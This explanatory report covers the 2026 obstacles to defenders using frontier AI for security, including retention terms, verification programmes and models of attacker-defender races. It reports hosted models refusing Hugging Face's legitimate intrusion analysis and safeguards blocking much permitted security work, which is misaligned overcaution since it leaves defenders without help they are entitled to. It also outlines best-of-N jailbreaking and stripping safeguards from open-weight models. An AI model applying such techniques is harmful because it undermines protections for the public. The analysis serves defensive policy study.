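# Barriers that keep defenders from using frontier AI models for security

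## How security teams use AI models, and why the terms of use matter

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. By 2026 the best could read large programs, find security flaws and write working attacks, and the people who defend computer systems began to use them. Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on the computers of the company that made them, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or of a cloud company. A security team must send its data there and accept the provider's terms to use one. The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

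Many organisations balk at the terms, fail to qualify for access, or find that the model refuses the work. The worry is that attackers face no such barriers and will pull ahead. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that at a national scale, attackers will exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them if defenders keep working at human speed. Whether the barriers would put defenders behind depends a good deal on what work defenders do and what they must show a model to get help with it.

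### From a flaw to an installed patch

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. Flaws can go unnoticed for years. In 2026, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. A flaw that attackers use before a fix is available is called a zero-day.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how a model finds flaws. Mozilla first had older models read risky code and report problems, but too many of the reports were false. It succeeded with a harness, a program that lets the model use tools. Through the harness, Mozilla tells the model that a certain file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model forms a guess, writes a test, runs it and discards the guess if nothing breaks. Mozilla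 ran many of these jobs at once on disposable virtual machines, with one file per job.

All this requires access to the source code. Mozilla gives up nothing by sharing it, since Firefox's code is already public. A bank's code is private, and it may contain credentials, personal data and trade secrets, according to Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Intersection of frontier AI and cybersecurity requires vigilance from in-house teams*.

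Next, someone has to judge whether each reported flaw is real, whether it is already known, and how bad it is. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calculates the cost of one confirmed flaw by adding the cost of generating the reports to the cost of checking them, then dividing the total by the number of reports that prove genuine.

A hypothetical example with round numbers shows how accuracy and price affect the cost of each confirmed flaw. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose a team runs a model a thousand times, and each run reads 500,000 tokens, writes 20,000 and produces one report. At the rates in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the runs cost $6,000. An engineer at $100 an hour who spends half an hour on each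 report adds $50,000. Each confirmed flaw then costs $224 if a quarter of the reports are genuine, or about $62 if nine in ten are. Doubling the model's price adds only $24 to the $224, so in this example accuracy affects the cost far more than price does.

Mozilla also saves effort by not building a full attack to prove each flaw is dangerous. It rates severity from how the browser crashes, assumes the worst, and spends the time saved on fixing flaws.

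A model can then draft a patch from the code, its tests and the report of the flaw. That report is sensitive because attackers could use it until the fix ships. People still review and release the patch. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, which shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Volunteer projects have less spare capacity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers of open-source software asked the company to send its findings more slowly. By convention, finders give the maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update.

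A patch only protects a system once someone installs it. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists common reasons for delay. The organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch, update other software that depends on the program, or deal with more urgent patches first. Sometimes the vendor has abandoned the product and will never release a patch. The organisation can then switch off the vulnerable feature, isolate the machine, or accept the risk. A model with access to an inventory of a hospital's machines might help decide what to patch first, but the hospital would still have to wait until it could take its systems down.

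These delays were growing before the newest models arrived. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of an annual study of data breaches, reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, the most common cause, and that the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the figures don't cover attackers' use of the models of 2026.

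### Detecting an intrusion and reconstructing it

In the rest of their work, defenders assume that an intruder may already be inside the company's network. Computers on the network record logins, connections and commands, and most of the alarms these records trigger are false. A model can read the alarms together and pick out the few that belong to one attack. After a break-in, it can use the records to determine what the intruder accessed, which passwords and keys to replace, and which actions were decoys.

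When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, it used models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The data was extremely sensitive and included live attack commands, malicious code and references to the company's own credentials. The hosted models that the company tried first refused to analyse it.

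### Where a request goes

When an engineer at an insurance company asks a hosted model to check a file of payment code, her software packs the file, some neighbouring files and perhaps an error log into a prompt with her question. That software may belong to a third company. The prompt travels encrypted across the internet, and the provider decrypts it so that the model can read it. Automated filters examine the request and may block it. If they let it through, the model writes an answer, which travels back the same way.

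Several copies of the data can remain after a task. OpenAI distinguishes two kinds in its developer documentation. Abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts and answers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. "Application state" is the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file, which can remain until the customer deletes it. If the model calls an outside service during the task, that service keeps data under its own rules.

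People may also read the content, though rarely. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the procedure for the company's strongest models. By default, no employee can open a stored conversation. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. When customers use these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored copy stays in that cloud.

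Some customers sign a contract for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. Even under ZDR, OpenAI may hold encrypted fragments of a prompt in a temporary cache for up to 24 hours, and it keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material. The filters still run under ZDR, so a company with a ZDR contract can still get a refusal.

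Retaining data is different from training on it, though people often confuse the two. Training uses the data to adjust a model, and some of it may later surface in answers to strangers. Retention means keeping a copy for a time. OpenAI has not trained on data from business customers of its API since March 2023 unless they opt in, but it stores that data for 30 days by default. Anthropic states in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. A promise not to train doesn't help a bank whose problem is that an outside company holds its customers' records at all.

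Providers have a reason to store prompts because some misuse is visible only across many of them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave reporters, in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

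### How the terms changed in 2026

The dispute over retention mainly concerns Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Anthropic offers the same underlying models in two lines: Mythos, for approved partners, and Fable, which is available to everyone and has stronger safeguards against misuse.

- April: Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before others had models as capable.
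- 9 June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived with mandatory 30-day retention. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, with no opt-out, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned its clients.
- 12 June: the US government barred foreign nationals from both models. To comply, Anthropic switched them off for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable 5 was back by 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
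- 19 August: OpenAI previewed a way to watch for misuse across conversations without its staff seeing the content, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).
- 1 September: Anthropic announced a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud storage, and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable until it was ready.

The default retention period is still thirty days. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists releases up to November, says the zero data retention (ZDR) option is temporary and can be withdrawn. For customers who qualified for ZDR, the strict rule lasted twelve weeks, but nobody could use Fable 5 for nearly three of those. The retention rule alone could therefore have kept them off the model for about nine weeks.

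### Obstacles besides retention

Fable 5's safeguards blocked much security work, regardless of what a customer agreed to about data storage. One way around this is Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the restrictions for professionals whose purpose it has checked, though in August it covered only the company's less capable Opus and Sonnet models, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic offered customers on an enterprise plan another option, a scanning product that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns only findings and suggested fixes.

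Price matters at the margin. Fable's rates are double those that Pesoli and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The skill required is probably a larger barrier. Mozilla built its harness on testing infrastructure it already had, and tuned it with the engineers who received the bugs. A water utility with one IT manager has no such infrastructure or engineers. Even Anthropic's remedy for the retention problem requires staff, because the warnings now go to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must find people to read them.

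### The argument in four links

The claim that these barriers favour attackers depends on four premises: careful organisations hold back from using the best models, what they forgo matters for their security, attackers are not held back in the same way, and this difference changes who wins. Evidence could disprove any of the four.

It is fairly clear that some organisations held back. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 a day after the release while its lawyers studied the retention terms, Reuters reported, citing The Verge. Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention hard to accept. But neither account shows how many security teams went without the model, or for how long.

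It is harder to tell what companies gave up by rejecting retention. A company that rejected it in June could keep using earlier Claude models under its old contract, and Mozilla had used one of those models to find serious flaws. The newer model seems much better. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, but it had also been improving its harness, so not all of the increase came from the model. And a bank that accepted retention got Fable, with its cyber safeguards, rather than Mythos. For security work, retention may not have been the barrier that mattered.

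CSIS notes that attackers can trick hosted models into helping them or strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Hugging Face said in July that its attacker was bound by no usage policy, while its own analysts met refusals. Fortune (2026) later reported that the attacker was a combination of OpenAI's own models, so the case is a poor guide to what criminals can obtain. Providers keep logs partly to catch attackers who use hosted models, so stopping log retention to help a bank could also help its attackers.

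The last link is the one most often taken for granted. Pesoli and colleagues argue that when flaws become easier to find, the shortage shifts to people who can check them and write and release patches, and that attackers have easier ways in than new flaws, such as stolen passwords. A company that takes weeks to install available patches will gain little from a longer list of flaws, but it could lose a great deal if attackers learn to exploit each published flaw within hours.

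## Models of when slow adoption by defenders helps attackers

A defender who adopts an AI model late loses little if attackers get it just as late, but may lose a great deal if attackers already have one as good. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have modeled this race mathematically. Their work shows which quantities decide the outcome, although many of the numbers they use are guesses.

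### Who finds a substitute first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a laboratory that keeps a powerful model from the public. People who want the model then look for a substitute, meaning anything that does the job well enough. An attacker might steal the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign competitor's model. A hospital might find another provider whose terms its lawyers accept, or run an open-weight model itself. The paper is about withheld models, but a bank that can't accept a provider's data retention rule must also find a substitute or go without.

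Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, find a substitute at a constant rate of λ_S a year, and defenders at a constant rate of λ_D. Someone who has searched for a year is therefore no more likely to succeed next week than someone who began today. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − exp(−λt).

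Commey's illustrative rates, which are assumed rather than estimated, are 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43. After one year, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders have one. A given defender still gets a substitute before a given attacker 42% of the time.

Commey compares the groups by how long each has the capability, and counts later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, a moment t years from now has a weight of exp(−ρt). Someone who finds a substitute at time T and keeps it therefore has exp(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of use. When the rate of finding one is constant, the average of exp(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ), so the expected total is:

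A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A rises with λ at any discount rate, so restriction gives attackers more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, nobody could have more than 2.86 discounted years. Attackers get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90, a difference of just over two months.

If criminals can download an open-weight model, λ_S is high, but defenders can download the same model. So someone who objects to a restriction on these grounds must also show that something slows defenders more than criminals, such as a legal review, a shortage of hardware or a rule against foreign software.

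Such friction lowers λ_D. If reviews and procurement halved it to 0.35, the attackers' advantage would grow from two months to about eight. A short delay matters much less. At a rate of 0.95, only 15% of attackers who started with nothing would find a substitute in the roughly nine weeks that the strict retention rule could have delayed some customers.

If a hostile state already has an equally good model, restricting access takes nothing from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that restriction is justified in this case only if the misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

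Much of that misuse would come from opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute and use whatever is easy to get. A public release helps each group only to the extent that its members would otherwise have gone without the capability. After one year, at the illustrative rates, release raises the chance of having it by 50 percentage points for a defender, 39 for a sophisticated attacker, and close to 100 for an opportunistic attacker. Removing a barrier for everyone is therefore a different policy from removing it only for defenders. If defenders instead find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, release raises a sophisticated attacker's chance after one year by 3.7 times as much as a defender's.

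Commey also works out how fast attackers must find substitutes before broad release beats control:

λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ is the yearly net loss from release if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the yearly harm those attackers do once they have the capability. If θ is 0.75, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so control is worth keeping only while attackers need more than about eleven months on average to find a substitute. The threshold falls if having more independent defenders greatly increases protection. If there is enough opportunistic misuse, no threshold exists, because control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

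In a fuller simulation, Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. Permanent control did best in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

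### Whether a head start lasts long enough

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get a model some time before its general release. Commey counts the window as a success only if a defender finishes deploying protection before the attacker finds a substitute and before the window closes. Let defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year, and let the window last τ years. The chance density for a defender who finishes at time t is μ exp(−μt), and the chance that the attacker still lacks a substitute is exp(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to τ gives the chance of success:

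μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would win if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. λ_S is 0.95 in every row of the table. The top row uses Commey's deployment rate of 2.5 a year; the other two rates are illustrative and don't come from Commey or from data.

| Average time to deploy | Six-month window | One-year window | Window that never closes |
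|---|---|---|---|
| About five months | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| Six months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| Two years | 18% | 26% | 34% |

For the slowest defenders, doubling the window raises the chance of success from 18% to 26%. Deploying in six months instead of two years would raise it to 52% without extending the window. Commey gives a harsher example, in which attackers need three months on average and defenders need two years. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and no extension can raise that above 11.1%.

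A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for this kind of work. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, studied more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found far more very long patching times than a constant rate predicts. Their data don't cover installing the patches, but if installation times follow the same pattern, defenders could average six months while a group of them take years.

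Commey also treats each search for a substitute as independent of the others. But the release of one strong open-weight model could give thousands of attackers and defenders a substitute on the same day. The difference between them would then be how quickly each could put it to use.

### Why the same model can speed up attackers more

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models how attackers and defenders use a capability once they have it. In its game, a laboratory chooses when to release a new model, and an attacker and a defender then race to exploit or fix up to three flaws. Each side can attempt one step a week. The attacker must find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it, and can then strike every week. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users take another nine weeks to install the patch, a figure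 from industry data on the average time to fix a flaw. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the program to identify the flaw.

A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average, and each side's average total time is the sum of the averages for its steps. The averages below are based on the paper's success rates and apply to a single flaw that the attacker finds independently.

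| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks to a working exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 13 |

The patch comes before the exploit when both sides have GPT-4o, a weak model from 2024, but after it when both have Mythos Preview. The last row shows a defender who is slow to adopt the new model. The laboratory in the game can't choose this outcome, but barriers to adoption could produce it. The patch then ships six weeks after the exploit is ready, instead of three.

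Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's larger gain to the defender's longer list of steps. The number of steps can't be the whole reason, because a model that doubled the success rate of every step would roughly halve the work on both sides. Installation also limits the defender's gain, because it takes nine weeks whatever model the software's maker uses. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the time to an exploit falls from 39 weeks to 7, but the time until every user has the patch falls only from 44 to 19. The estimated success rate also rises more for writing an exploit (6.5-fold) than for writing a patch (3.4-fold) or testing one (3.1-fold).

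In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's losses hardly change. The researchers call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who runs to stay in place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker only has Opus 4.6, the defender's losses fall by more than a quarter. The best release policy for Mythos Preview in the game gives the defender about 168 days of exclusive access.

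The researchers' main claim is that early access for defenders is the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. For each of four successive model releases, they drew 150 sets of success rates from a range of plausible values and solved the game for every set. Nobody had measured these rates, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the weekly chance of success for each step from the same benchmark results. The range of plausible values is the spread of the five estimates, so it reflects how much one language model's answers vary with the role it is given. If GPT-5.1 is wrong about how benchmark scores translate into weekly progress, all five estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

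The result also depends on how much a delay costs the laboratory, and there is no public data on this. The researchers chose a cost from the range where a window of intermediate length is best. Early access always helps the defender in this game, so the 80% to 95% figure mostly reflects how often the benefit exceeded the chosen cost.

The game has a single defender, who starts using the new model in the first week and can see the attacker's progress. It therefore leaves out the legal reviews, refusals and staff shortages that delay real defenders. In a test of the success rates, the defender's rates for writing and testing patches mattered most, more than the rate for finding flaws. Barriers to using a model for patching may therefore do more harm than barriers to using it to find flaws.

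### What changes as both sides invest more

A longer-term hope is that AI will help defenders find nearly all their flaws, leaving attackers with nothing to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, made this argument precise. Take a program with N flaws, of which the attacker's effort turns up A and the defender's D. If each side searches at random and the defender fixes everything it finds, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is:

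min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find 20, attackers have 16 that defenders missed. If each side finds 50, attackers have 25. The number falls back to 16 when each side finds 80, and to zero when each finds all 100. Equal growth in effort therefore helps attackers at first, then helps defenders once they have found most of the flaws.

Defenders fare much worse when only attackers improve. If attackers go from 20 to 80 while the defender stays at 20, the attackers end up with 64 flaws that the defender missed, four times as many as when both sides reach 80.

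Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen more often with automated tools than with human researchers. If so, a defender benefits from using the same AI model as its attackers rather than a different one.

Defenders come out ahead only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, and fix what they find. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, doubt that most organisations will invest enough to do this. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Many firms have managed with weak security because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer richer targets. If AI makes each attack cheaper, these firms become worth attacking.

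Yun and colleagues model open flaws as a queue. New flaws arrive, the defender patches some at a fixed rate, and attackers exploit more of them as the queue grows. In an example where five flaws arrive per unit of time and the defender can patch at most 2.5, attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes arrivals, patching and attacks all four times faster, attackers exploit 8.24, four times as many. If the defender gets no help from AI, attackers exploit 13.23.

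The last figure looks too low. A flaw leaves this queue only when someone patches or exploits it, so with 20 arriving and at most 2.5 patched, attackers must exploit at least 17.5 in the long run. A higher figure strengthens the point about defenders without AI, but the example assumes that AI quadruples the number of new flaws, which causes much of the damage.

Two other models treat patching as a limit separate from discovery. According to *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), finding flaws faster is not enough when an organisation can't keep up with repairs, because the backlog leaves it exposed. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. A provider that dropped its retention rule would help defenders find flaws and perhaps write patches, but not install them.

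### Contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

Experiments can check some of these assumptions. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents on a commercial hacking platform. The teams defended identical vulnerable computers and used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. On each team, one agent tried to break into the opponent's computer while another tried to secure the team's own.

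Defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 attempts (54%), while attackers broke in on 13 of 46 (28%). The defenders' lead disappeared when the researchers scored defence more strictly. Defenders patched a flaw and kept their services running throughout in only 24% of attempts. Agents often broke something else, for instance by changing remote login settings. When the researchers also required that no attacker got in, the defenders' success rate fell to 15%.

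The attackers' 28% is higher than both of the stricter defence scores, but the sample is too small to show whether attackers had a real advantage. For the strictest measure, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-percentage-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. The result is therefore equally compatible with a large advantage for attackers, although Balassone and colleagues take the lack of a significant difference as evidence against claims that AI favours them.

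The setting was also unusual, because defenders had full control of their machines from the start while attackers had only an address. The fifteen-minute matches were too short for many attacks, and more than half ended in draws. The model dates from May 2025. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software, and the paper recommends that software to defenders.

The scoring problem is general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things people mean by the balance, including how likely countries are to attack, how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do. It suggests that a single verdict on which side AI favours would probably not be very useful. A bank that must keep its payment system running would care about the stricter scores.

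Results for newer models are also mixed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software in five environments whose flaws had no public fix, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. Repairs had to keep the program working. They scored higher than attacks in two environments and lower in three. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. The researchers scored attacks and repairs by different rules, so the direction of a gap between them is more informative than its size.

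They also tested three older models on 209 published flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. With the same agent software, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, a gain of 40 exploits but only three repairs. The panel in *The Oracle's Gambit* estimated a similar imbalance for the step up to Mythos Preview. One pair of models is weak evidence, but these are test results rather than estimates.

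Heldt and colleagues also kept attacking after a defender had stopped the first exploit. Another exploit worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18%. Some intervals covered unfinished repairs, so this isn't the failure rate of finished patches. The result still weakens Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that a flaw becomes harmless once the defender has found it.

### What needs measuring

Commey lists six quantities needed for a decision about access, none of which has yet been measured. The first two determine whether restriction gives attackers more time with a capability, and the third determines whether a head start is useful.

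- The time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route. Commey cites an estimate that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, but a release date doesn't show when a criminal group can use the model.
- The time and money that different kinds of defenders need to get a substitute they may lawfully use. A software company and a public hospital probably differ a great deal.
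- The time from access to working protection, including how widely it varies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that firms with early access to a strong model disclosed far more flaws, but a disclosed flaw isn't yet an installed patch.
- The number of attackers who would act only if a model were easy to get, and the harm they would do.
- The extra protection that comes from giving more defenders access, and whether it costs more to turn a model's abilities into protection or into attacks.
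- How often providers' controls block legitimate security work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on the defender's own systems.

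## What providers and governments require of security users

How long a defender waits for a usable model depends partly on rules set by providers and governments. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of their rules on help pages and revise them often. Anthropic changed the conditions of its programme for security professionals at least three times between April and December 2026. The date of each version matters because a bank that gave up in April might have qualified by October.

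### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) contracts had exceptions even before June. In May 2026, Anthropic reserved the right to store prompts and answers to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always kept the results of its automated filters.

From 9 June, the 30-day retention rule covered Mythos-class models on every platform that offered them. Anthropic deleted stored prompts and answers after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them longer. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. According to Anthropic's notice, it affected only organisations that had arranged for zero data retention (ZDR), either directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

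Anthropic gave best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of misuse that is visible only across many requests. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. The company also mentioned espionage and extortion campaigns, and criminals who use a customer's stolen credentials, which endangers the customer too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that retention also helped it study jailbreaks, but conceded that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

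Customers could turn on retention for one workspace, a separate area within an account, and keep ZDR in the others. On Microsoft's cloud, they needed a second subscription to do this. This option helps a security team much less than a team that writes marketing software, because the security team would lose ZDR in the workspace that holds its records of unpatched flaws and intrusions.

The customers' objections were mostly legal and contractual. Many told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data would mean notifying all of their own customers and updating contracts. Some also work under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Limiting how many people at Anthropic could open a flagged conversation did not resolve this, because those people were not the customer's own cleared staff.

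Not every regulated organisation is legally barred from accepting retention, though. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood on 4 December 2026, advises organisations that handle American patients' health records to sign an agreement under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and says they don't also need ZDR. That agreement relies on encryption, access controls and audit records rather than immediate deletion, and some configurations under it can include Mythos-class models. The obstacle for an American hospital may therefore be its own policy or its lawyers' caution rather than a statute.

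### The September exemption

In a partial reversal on 1 September 2026, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable until they could move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its system of customer-held logs (*Made with Fable 5.1*). The exemption covers a customer's own internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts organisations that qualify, and others can request it. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that submitting it does not guarantee access.

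The reversal was aimed at large customers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June policy still applies to subscribers without an enterprise arrangement. The reversal restored little for small firms on Anthropic's Team plan, because zero data retention (ZDR) had never covered that plan's ordinary chat interface.

EFS entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that it was available through Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage. The Stack pointed out that customers must still keep the data where Anthropic's systems can scan it. This suits a bank that objects to outsiders holding its records,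 but it helps less when an organisation has promised to delete them.

By December, Anthropic was calling the older contract "Legacy ZDR" in its documentation. Mythos-class models are unavailable under it unless Anthropic expressly authorises them. Neither Legacy ZDR nor EFS covers stored files, running code on Anthropic's servers or the connector that links a model to outside tools, among other features. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block these features, so an engineer who turns on code execution could move sensitive data back under ordinary retention without seeing an error message.

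### OpenAI's power to withdraw zero retention

OpenAI also decides who gets ZDR. Its November 2026 terms offer approved customers either ZDR or a looser option called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps prompts and answers out of the monitoring logs but lets features store the data they need to work. In return, these customers are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

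OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for both options for a specific customer, after notifying the customer in writing. It can do this through Private Retention or Safety Retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no one reads it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its filters flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. OpenAI uses Safety Retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

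Anthropic's rule applied to everyone who wanted to use a model on its public list. OpenAI's clause lets most customers keep zero data retention (ZDR), but it is harder to plan around because a bank can't know whether it will get a letter for the next model. Outsiders also can't tell how many letters OpenAI has sent.

### Verified access and the demand for retention

A provider that offers verified access lets approved users make requests that would be dangerous if others made them, such as testing whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. This gives the provider more reason to monitor their use of the model, and Anthropic made data retention a condition of its Cyber Verification Program (CVP).

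Many organisations with ZDR therefore could not get the cyber features they most needed. In April 2026 the application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, described organisations on ZDR as "not currently eligible" and directed them to a sales representative. If a bank's analyst found a strange program on a payment server and the model refused to examine it, the bank could accept the refusal or give up ZDR and apply. This exclusion came two months before the 30-day rule and applied to less capable models, so dropping that rule alone would not have solved the problem.

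By July, a zero-data-retention customer could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, cloud services for running AI models, could not join, whatever data terms they accepted.

The larger change came in an early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which allowed organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos to use the programme with zero data retention (ZDR) on every model it covered. The exemption had begun as a concession on general-purpose models, and was now also the way into the security programme.

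Verified access normally requires that people can review automated warnings, which Bedrock doesn't yet support. On Bedrock, the programme is therefore open only to organisations with a retention exemption. Bedrock customers who are willing to accept retention have to wait or use another route.

Data stored in Google's cloud normally stays there. But a customer who wants verified access through Google's Agent Platform (the successor to Vertex AI in Anthropic's instructions) must sign a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. A customer who chose Google to keep its data from Anthropic therefore gives up that advantage to get fewer refusals.

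### Joining Anthropic's programme in December 2026

As of 2 December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable model. In the table, a red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
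| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

A team doesn't need Defense Access to review its own code, patch known flaws or sort through alerts. For other security work, the programme's stated requirements are fairly light. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details, describes its security work, and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days.

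Even these conditions would exclude many firms for now, since most businesses in the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite lacked two-factor authentication. From 15 December the standard rises again, requiring phishing-resistant logins and banning long-lived API keys. Anthropic has a sound reason for this, since a stolen account with relaxed safeguards would be valuable to a criminal, but the firms with the weakest security have the most to do before they can apply.

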